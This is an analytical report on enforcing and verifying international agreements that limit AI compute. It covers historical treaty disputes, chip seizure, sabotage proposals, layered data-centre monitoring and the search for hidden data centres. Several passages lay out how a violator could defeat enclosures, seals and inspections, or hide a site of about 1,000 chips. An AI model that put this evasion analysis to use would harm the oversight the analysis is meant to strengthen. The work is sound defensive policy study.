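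The result is sensitive to how much a state values winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit falls to about 0.56, so a modest head start would make cheating attractive. A 33 per cent risk of catastrophe would raise it back to about 0.75. Aarne and Petrie base their 10 per cent figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate for outcomes as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. They reason that the risk would be higher without coordination. In the model, each government's choice depends on the risk it believes exists, which may be far lower than the researchers' estimate.

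One of their general conclusions contains an algebraic error. They write that cooperation is stable whatever the cheater's chance of winning if *P(doom)* exceeds 1/*U(W)*, but the threshold that follows from the inequality is 1 − 1/*U(W)*. The two are equal only when *U(W)* is 2. If winning is worth 4, the risk of catastrophe must exceed 75 per cent, not 25 per cent. The error does not affect the 0.74 in the example, but it makes agreements look more stable than they are when the value of winning is large.

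Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat defeat by a rival as equal to extinction, and that correcting this could make cheating more tempting. If losing were worth 0.5 in their example, the limit would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. In the model, cheating is also all or nothing, and any detected violation ends the agreement. Real disputes usually begin with something smaller, such as a refused inspection. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could survive a small violation if the violator then accepted more intrusive inspections, although discovering one secret data centre would make others wonder how many more there were.

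The kind of agreement affects what happens after it collapses. If the agreement only verifies what operators do, both sides still have large numbers of unrestricted chips and can start forbidden work at once, which risks a sudden race. If the chips themselves block forbidden work, a state that has found a way around the block can gain a larger lead because its rival's chips are still restricted.

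### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect in April 1992. Within months, inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon, more often than it had declared. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. On 9 February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both sites, and North Korea refused.

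The first formal steps came quickly. On 25 February, the agency's board gave North Korea a month to comply. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the board reported the country to the Security Council on 1 April. On 11 May, three months after the original request, the Council passed a resolution that called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

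North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 and kept negotiating. In spring 1994 it removed the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors preserve evidence of the reactor's past operation. The United States considered air strikes, but a war could have devastated Seoul, which was already within range of North Korean artillery. It also pressed for sanctions, which China opposed. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang in June opened the way to a deal, which the two governments signed on 21 October 1994, more than 20 months after the request.

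North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal let it put off the special inspection until much of the reactor project was complete, and the inspection never took place. This failed the deterrence condition, because North Korea benefited from refusing the inspection. But the deal also limited what it could gain, because inspectors monitored the freeze until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over a North Korean nuclear test in October 2006, more than 13 years after the refused inspection.

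### The missile treaty

The dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty moved even more slowly. American officials came to believe that Russia had begun testing the 9M729, a banned ground-launched cruise missile, in about 2008. They raised the issue with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014. The treaty's routine inspections had ended in 2001, so the case rested on American intelligence, much of which the government kept secret. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of violating the treaty too.

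By early 2017, American officials said that Russia had deployed the missile. That December, the United States restricted exports to two Russian companies connected with it. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would leave the treaty, gave formal notice in February 2019 and left on 2 August 2019, five years after the public accusation.

Leaving the treaty let the United States develop missiles of its own, which hurt Russia, but it also removed the legal limit that Russia had broken. European governments had for years been wary of a response that would end a treaty meant to protect them. Governments could be similarly reluctant to respond to violations of an AI chip agreement if ending it would free both sides to train whatever they liked.

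Both cases are imperfect guides because North Korea was poor and isolated, Russia had a large nuclear arsenal, and neither violation involved goods supplied by a few foreign companies. But in both disputes, the evidence arrived long before any serious penalty. Nuclear and missile programmes take years to mature, so negotiators still had something to bargain over despite the delay, whereas a fleet of 100,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in three days.

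### When a state seizes the chips

An overt violator might expel the inspectors, disconnect its data centres from the licensing service and take over chips that foreign companies own on its territory. Russia did something similar with aircraft in 2022. After sanctions required foreign companies to end their leases, Russia let its airlines re-register the planes and keep flying them. Hundreds of aircraft worth billions of dollars stayed in the country. Economic penalties can therefore prompt a country to seize foreign assets, as well as punish it for doing so.

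Open seizure spares everyone the work of attribution, and governments can then act much faster.

| Event | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Russia invades Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | Western governments announce restrictions on Russia's central bank reserves, 26 February | 2 days |
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Security Council imposes a trade embargo, 6 August | 4 days |
| IAEA requests a special inspection in North Korea, February 1993 | United States and North Korea sign a deal, October 1994 | 20 months |
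| United States publicly accuses Russia over its missile, July 2014 | United States leaves the treaty, August 2019 | 5 years |

Governments can decide quickly on a diplomatic or economic response without getting a quick result. Iraq stayed in Kuwait until a military coalition drove it out almost seven months later, and Russia kept fighting in Ukraine.

How long the chips' protection would delay the state depends on the state's preparations. Suppose it seizes the fictional data centre's 100,000 H100s and has already developed a way through the enclosures and licence checks. If one team needs a day per chip, 500 teams would take 200 days to open them all. But the state could use each chip as soon as a team had finished with it. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed and one training run could add them as they became available, the run would reach 10^25 operations in about 34 days. If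 each chip took ten minutes to open and the teams worked around the clock, the run would take less than four days.

Governments could announce sanctions within 34 days, but the sanctions would have had little effect on the violator by then. In the four-day case, the run could finish before the allies agreed on a statement. A state that seized the chips without a working method would face a longer delay and might ruin many chips while looking for a method. Other governments would not know which case applied, so they would have to plan for the shorter one.

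Responding states could save time by agreeing on the response beforehand. For example, chip exports, spare parts and technical support might stop automatically on the day a state expelled inspectors. Automatic penalties raise *r*, but they leave less room for judgement. A rule that punished every lost connection could have penalised the operators of the Delta supercomputer for a connection lost because of a tornado, so the trigger has to be something that doesn't happen by accident.

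The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a mechanism for restoring United Nations sanctions, known as snapback. Any participant in good standing could start a 30-day process that restored the sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and a single permanent member could block that vote. Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, on schedule. But the three governments had taken six years to decide to use the mechanism after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019.

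### Sabotage and mutual assured AI malfunction

When diplomacy is too slow, states could turn to sabotage to try to stop a violator from benefiting, rather than penalise it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on a training run, then openly attack power supplies, and finally bomb data centres. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

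The proposal is appealing because it needs no treaty and no trust. Its supporters also argue that states already have the means to damage training runs, because data centres are large, depend on outside electricity and run complicated software. Damaging a training run causes financial loss but doesn't necessarily kill anyone, so a threat to do it may be easier to believe than a nuclear threat. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reduce the danger further by placing data centres away from cities and making clear which attacks count as more serious than others.

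Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a rival may not see a dangerous project in time. A breakthrough in software may leave few outward signs, unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. States might then strike harmless projects or miss the dangerous one, and pressure to spy more closely could also cause a crisis.

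It is also unclear how much a successful attack would achieve. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. An AI developer can keep copies of its model in several places and resume training elsewhere. If *q* is 0.95 and *r* is 0.3, a violator has a more than 70 per cent chance of keeping its gain even if every attack succeeds completely. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on a threat that nobody has to carry out if it works, MAIM relies on states being willing to attack a nuclear-armed rival each time they suspect it of getting too far ahead.

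Better verification would answer part of the objection, because states that can inspect each other's data centres have less need to guess. But a list of chips and their locations would help an attacker choose targets, so a state that fears sabotage would have another reason to refuse inspections. Force can also end the inspections it was supposed to support. After the attacks on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA lost track of the enriched uranium it had been measuring.

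### The 2025 draft agreement

A 2025 draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute combines inspections with an explicit right to use force. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before it can be done safely. The draft goes this far because the institute considers such a system a threat to human survival.

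The mildest response Koopmanschap and Barten describe applies before anyone has proved a violation. Operators would have to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that the chips stayed off. This avoids the problem of attribution, because nobody has to establish why verification failed. Operators would have a reason to cooperate, since they lose the use of the chips in the meantime. However, the rule depends on the host letting inspectors stay, so it offers little against an overt violator.

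For serious threats, the draft provides for "protective actions" against both members and non-members. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military means. The draft requires such actions to be necessary and proportionate, and treats them as a last resort. Except in emergencies, states should first try measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council.

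Writing the threat of force into the treaty may make it more credible and make the consequences of a violation clearer, but it leaves open who would carry out the threat. A coalition led by the United States and China might force a small state to stop, but if one of them were the violator, the other would have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. A state outside the treaty would also never have agreed to the provision. The provision makes most sense to a government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone, and much less to one that sees AI as an economic opportunity.

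The draft is less specific about people who break its limits on AI research. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that each member need only ensure it "prohibits and prevents" the restricted research, and that penalties could plausibly include prison. Scher guesses that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative and dependent on credible enforcement.

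### American threats against countries that tolerate evasion

The measures that exist today are much narrower, and most are American. Under a November 2026 US rule on chip exports and remote access, the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures against them, including import restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Foreign people and companies involved in evasion could face temporary export bans or a place on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

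Threatening the host country makes sense when the smuggler is a shell company that can disappear. Malaysia sells a great deal to the United States, so import restrictions could cost it far more than it earns from diverted chips. That makes *L* large, but *r* is uncertain because the restrictions would also hurt Malaysian exporters unconnected to AI and the American companies that buy from them, and because the department has promised only to consider such measures. The department has also not said how much evasion must occur before it would treat a government as tolerating it.

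Entity List designations are more familiar and easier to target. They can ruin an established data-centre company that needs American chips, but the owner of a shell company can register another. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for public comments on the rule, so its terms may still change.

### The US–China channel

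The only new arrangements between the United States and China are for communication. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

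A channel like this could help with the request for an explanation, the second step after an anomaly. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how the government responsible could now assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A quick call might prevent retaliation for an accident if the other government believed the caller.

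Basic details were still unsettled before the two leaders attended a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text defined an incident and who would be at each end. The announcements do not mention chip inspections, declared data centres or penalties. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

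The governments may also have little to report over a hotline, since officials can warn of an incident only if someone has told them about it. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary published in Spanish, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of just $15 million a year. China's government has more authority over its companies, but divides AI supervision among several agencies.

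## How the measures work together

Suppose the fictional data centre of 100,000 H100s has all the measures. A tamper-responsive enclosure surrounds each four-chip tray, and technicians need the inspectors' permission to open one for a repair. Hall cameras and electronic seals on the rack doors report to the inspectors live. Each chip sends an "all OK" signal every five minutes, answers a location check once a day and needs a new operating licence every week. Inspectors examine 300 random chips a month and watch the gates. Today's chips could not support all of this, so the example is close to a best case.

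### Four events in one data centre

| Event | First warning | How soon | What could hide it | Response that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alters 1,000 chips in place | Seals and missing signals, or random sampling if those fail | Minutes, or about a month | Genuine repairs, or changes made over the network | Switch off the suspect chips, examine them and demand an explanation |
| Thief takes a model's weights through one chip | The enclosure, or an intelligence report if it fails | Milliseconds, or months, or never | A genuine repair | Erase the keys in time, or trace whoever has the model |
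| Smuggler diverts 2,000 chips | Gate checks and missing signals, or a missed installation deadline | Minutes, or about 30 days | Replicas, false scrap records or extracted keys | Refuse new licences, trace the chips and punish those involved |
| State expels the inspectors | The expulsion itself | At once | Nothing, though the state can hide its preparations | Refuse new licences and impose sanctions |

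An operator could alter 1,000 chips during announced repairs, without opening any other trays. The data centre replaces about 450 failed chips a year, and each repair opens a tray of four, so technicians get access to as many as 1,800 chips a year. The seals and cameras would record only the announced repairs, but inspectors could use those records to choose which chips to examine. If the operator had altered 1,000 of the 1,800, inspectors who examined five of the 1,800 at random would have a 98 per cent chance of finding an altered chip, compared with 5 per cent if they drew the five from the whole data centre.

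Random sampling across the data centre would probably expose the operator within a month, but that may be too slow. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s perform 10^24 operations in 29 days, so under the lowest limit the operator could finish a forbidden run between two rounds of sampling. The altered chips would need nearly ten months to reach 10^25, and inspectors would have drawn nine or ten samples by then.

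A thief who wants a model's weights needs much less time, so the enclosure has to stop the theft as it happens. If the enclosure fails, the monthly sample has a 0.3 per cent chance of including the compromised chip. A one-terabyte model would fill the memory of 13 H100s, so the thief would probably have to use the chip to request the rest from other machines, and somebody might notice the traffic. Ansari cites research suggesting that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect. But a terabyte also fits on a drive that a technician can carry in a pocket. Even if the data centre's operator is the victim and cooperates fully, investigators cannot retrieve every copy.

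Diverting 2,000 chips is much harder to hide, because they fill 28 racks. Their signals would stop within minutes, and a random sample of 300 would have a 99.8 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. An operator who reported them as scrap would be claiming more than four years of ordinary failures at once. The smuggler's best chance is before installation, when custody is weakest.

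Speed matters because the chips are hard to find once they are gone. A building with 2,000 H100s draws about two megawatts, which is too little for satellites to pick out reliably. If the new owner cannot defeat the licence check, the chips stop working within a week. Otherwise, they could perform 10^25 operations in about five months.

When a state expels the inspectors, it ends the sampling, the gate checks and the return requests on the same day, and it can switch off the cameras. Licences might still stop the chips, but weekly licences could expire too late to prevent a run of 10^25 operations, which the 100,000 H100s can finish in three days. Other governments could probably still see from satellite images whether such a large site was running.

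### When failures multiply

Having several measures helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a violator has to get past the seals, the signals and the random sample, and each misses the violation 20 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of escaping all three is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that something disables all three together. The chance of escape becomes:

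0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.058, or 5.8 per cent

Suppose three measures each miss a violation 20 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that a single cause disables all three, the figure rises to about 5.8 per cent, roughly seven times as high. Adding a fourth measure that also misses 20 per cent of the time, and that the same cause can disable, reduces it only to 5.2 per cent. Cutting the chance of the shared failure from 5 to 1 per cent would reduce it to 1.8 per cent without any new measure.

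Testing the measures separately would not reveal the problem. Each would miss 24 per cent of violations overall, and multiplying those rates would give a 1.4 per cent chance that a violation escapes every measure, about a quarter of the true figure.

One corrupt site manager could cause several measures to fail together. The manager approves repairs, explains lost signals and decides which employees accompany the inspectors. A corrupt one could schedule false repairs, blame the missing signals on them and swap out the altered chips before an inspector reached the rack. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case similarly allege that the same small group supplied the false leases, the replicas and the friendly auditor.

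The host also controls the electricity and the network. A power cut can stop the signals, the live camera feeds and the location checks at once, and the host can claim that the grid failed. Batteries keep the cameras recording, but inspectors will not see the footage until somebody restores the connection or lets them in.

The measures can also fail together for less visible reasons. Attestation, the "all OK" signals and the location checks rely on the chip's secret key, so anyone who extracts it can defeat all three. Random sampling and return requests both depend on a complete chip registry. If one company makes the electronics for both the cameras and the seals, a hidden flaw could affect both.

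A violator can also choose when to act. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that an attacker can practise in secret on a copy of the monitoring system and use only the attacks that work reliably. The average miss rate may therefore understate how often real attacks go undetected. If a state builds a full replica of the data centre and waits until its method gets past every measure, the chance of catching it could be close to zero, even if miss rates were low in earlier tests.

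Inspectors can make it less likely that one failure will disable several measures by keeping the measures independent of each other. The cameras could have their own power supply and a satellite link. One team could approve repairs and another could examine chips, and neither should report to the site manager. Cankaya proposes building monitoring devices from parts with separate supply chains and having them check each other's results. This costs more than buying everything from one supplier, but it may improve detection more than another layer of cameras would.

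### How much to trust the hardware

Proposals differ on how much to rely on the chips' own protections. Aarne and Petrie want to rely mainly on protected chips eventually, with random inspections for as long as nobody can fully trust the enclosures. They expect existing commercial designs to be inadequate, partly because manufacturers rush to release new products. Physical defences are harder to verify than software, which engineers can sometimes prove meets its specification.

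Rivals could use several methods to build an enclosure that both trust. They could design it together and justify every choice to each other. They could place one side's enclosure inside the other's, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. Each side could also make the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them secure, but the rival would have to check them for microphones and back doors.

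O'Gara and colleagues want research to prioritise protecting chips against physical tampering. They argue that hardware mechanisms might be most valuable where governments cannot trust legal remedies or other existing approaches, and a mechanism used there has to withstand a determined owner. Equipment that attackers can use to image or alter chips is also getting cheaper. Their proposals include enclosures that detect disturbances in radio waves, and chips that damage themselves beyond repair when somebody breaks in. They also list routine audits among several layers of defence.

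O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts from destructive protection could disrupt training. If one enclosure in 100 destroyed its chips by mistake each year, the fictional data centre would lose 250 trays, or 1,000 chips, which is more than twice as many as it loses to ordinary failures.

Cankaya assumes the opposite, that two hostile states will not trust the same processor any time soon. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides would trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A saboteur can alter a chip during manufacture in ways nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya therefore treats guards, access controls and inspections as prerequisites, and uses tamper-evident seals and signing keys only as extra layers.

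The proposed system checks the work rather than the chip:

1. Optical splitters copy the traffic between the AI servers and the outside world.
2. Simple devices called network taps turn the copy into hashes and send only these to the inspecting side. The operator keeps the data.
3. The inspecting side later picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers in the same facility.
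4. Each side's own computer checks that the data match the hashes, reruns the declared work and looks for anything forbidden.
5. A result leaves the facility only if both computers agree. Disagreement triggers an investigation.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but both have to trust parts such as the splitters, fused strands of glass that an inspector can check under a microscope. Because the operator keeps the data, inspectors can re-examine old records with better software, and a violator has to guess what that software will be able to find.

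This approach would help most with the 1,000 altered chips. Forbidden work could show up as traffic that the declared work does not explain, so inspectors would not need to find signs of tampering. The design would also work with existing chips. Cankaya wants it to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent.

Cankaya has asked experts to find mistakes in the proposal, which is still a working draft. Cankaya does not yet know how feasible it is to account for all the traffic leaving an AI server, much of which is unrelated to training or running models. A mismatch might come from cheating, a random memory error or faulty checking software, and the two sides would have to agree on a procedure for investigating it. The taps also cannot monitor a chip that has left the building, and a host that expels the guards can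 remove the taps.

How much to rely on hardware therefore depends partly on the kind of violation. Outside checks can deal with altered chips and large diversions, but if someone steals model weights or a country expels the inspectors, little is left except the chips' own protection.

### Published ratings

Two reviews from 2026 rate many of these measures. Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks on exported chips that governments could introduce within about a year. Ansari assessed how close each of 20 mechanisms was to working. The cost column below gives each measure's main expense and is separate from both sets of ratings.

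| Measure | Main cost | Access needed (Avellar and Grunewald) | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Maturity (Avellar and Grunewald) | Readiness (Ansari) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Inspectors' time and travel | Invasive | High | Established | Currently deployable |
| Random return requests | Couriers, storage and trained staff | Relatively invasive | High | Novel | Not rated |
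| Remote video inspections | Cameras and auditors' time | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Medium | Relatively established | Not rated |
| Auditor-directed walkthroughs | Auditors' and employees' time | Relatively invasive | Medium | Relatively established | Not rated |
| Location checks by signal delay | Firmware and landmark servers | Not invasive | High | Novel | Near-term |
| Export document checks | Paperwork | Not invasive | Low | Relatively established | Not rated |
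| Chip registry | Record-keeping | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Near-term |
| Off-switches in the chip | New chip designs | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | New processors and enclosures | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Requires R&D |

All these ratings are judgements, not field test results. Avellar and Grunewald assessed costs without formal modelling. Ansari rated readiness from published work, without a panel of experts, and noted that companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

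Both reviews are favourable about location checks, but they draw on the same 2024 study by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne. An error in that study could have affected both, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent reviews would provide.

The ratings also measure different things. "Established" means that somebody already uses a measure or something close to it, so inspections remain established even if the Super Micro defendants fooled one. Avellar and Grunewald had smugglers and illicit buyers in mind, but a government that controls the building and the police outside it is a harder opponent. Neither review rates seals or limits on disconnecting chips, though both would give some of the earliest warnings in the fictional data centre.

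Using the measures in sequence reduces cost and intrusion. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running location checks continuously, confirming the results periodically by video, and keeping inspectors in reserve. However, this makes the measures less independent, because if a violator can fake the location check, nothing may prompt the more expensive inspection. Some inspections should therefore take place at random, whatever the cheaper checks show.

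Ansari finds that the mechanisms most important to a treaty tend to be the least mature. Physical inspection is an exception because it would be central to a treaty and is ready now. For mechanisms built into chips, Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use. Ansari also warns that governments can require new features only while a few companies make the advanced chips, and estimates that this period will end between about 2032 and 2036. These dates are speculative, but they suggest that a treaty signed soon would have to rely mainly on people and equipment outside the chip.

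### Compute that nobody declared

The fictional data centre could pass every check while a secret one operated a kilometre away. Nuclear inspectors missed this kind of secret activity in Iraq, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They regularly visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at secret sites elsewhere.

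The scale of Iraq's nuclear programme became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991, when a defector described it and the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. The inspectors' reliance on routine checks was part of the problem, but Western intelligence agencies had also missed much of the programme, so more spying alone might not have exposed it.

There could be many unregistered AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. The researchers expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is ten times as many as in the fictional data centre, though nobody has shown that they are in one place or that anyone is hiding them.

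How easily outsiders could find a secret data centre depends on its size. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the time each site would need to perform 10^25 operations if its chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What outsiders might see | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant | 3 days |
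| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers that are unusual for a building of its size | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | Nearly 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years |

Satellites work best at the top of this range. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their limit of about 10,000 chips mainly on this work, but caution that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. However, the test did not include sites that anyone was trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

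A site with 1,000 chips could therefore avoid detection by satellite and still finish a large training run within a year. Its operators would need a source of chips, such as a smuggler or old stock that never entered the registry. Chips from a crate that disappears on its way to the fictional data centre may end up at such a site, so a diversion needs a quick response.

Electricity records can help where the images are unclear, because data centres draw a steady load day and night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States. A one-megawatt load is even less distinctive. The records also come from the local electricity company, and a government hiding a data centre could order the company to falsify them or build its own generators.

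Intelligence agencies can look for the people involved as well as the building. Aarne and Petrie suggest watching for AI researchers who suddenly change their habits, factories that may have become data centres, and possible front companies. They cite the secret Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, which intelligence had found and inspectors had not. It is an awkward precedent for a treaty, because Israel destroyed the reactor without first asking inspectors to visit.

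Whistleblowers could expose a site that looks ordinary from outside. If 50 people knew about a secret data centre and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 64 per cent. With five people, it would be 10 per cent. A state could reduce both figures by threatening everyone's families, which could silence many employees at once. An agreement could offer rewards and asylum, but these would help only people who could get a message out.

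A tip from any of these sources may be wrong. Suppose there is one secret data centre among 10,000 possible buildings, and a search method has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it but also flags 1 per cent of the other buildings. The method would produce about 100 false alarms, and any given alarm would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being right. Combining it with power records or a witness would narrow the list, provided those sources were wrong about different buildings. Cankaya warns against acting on ambiguous evidence, citing governments' overconfident claims before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later failed to find them.

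Inspectors need the right to visit undeclared sites so they can check a tip before governments act on it. In 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved a model protocol that gives its inspectors more information and wider access, but it binds only the states that accept it. An agreement on AI chips would need to grant similar access from the start and include rules to protect unrelated secrets in buildings that inspectors search by mistake.

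Tracking new chips from the factory would make the search for hidden chips easier. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if no new chips can escape tracking, inspectors have to search only when the agreement begins. Any chips they missed would remain useful for a long time, because chips wear out slowly and better training methods would let them produce more capable models.
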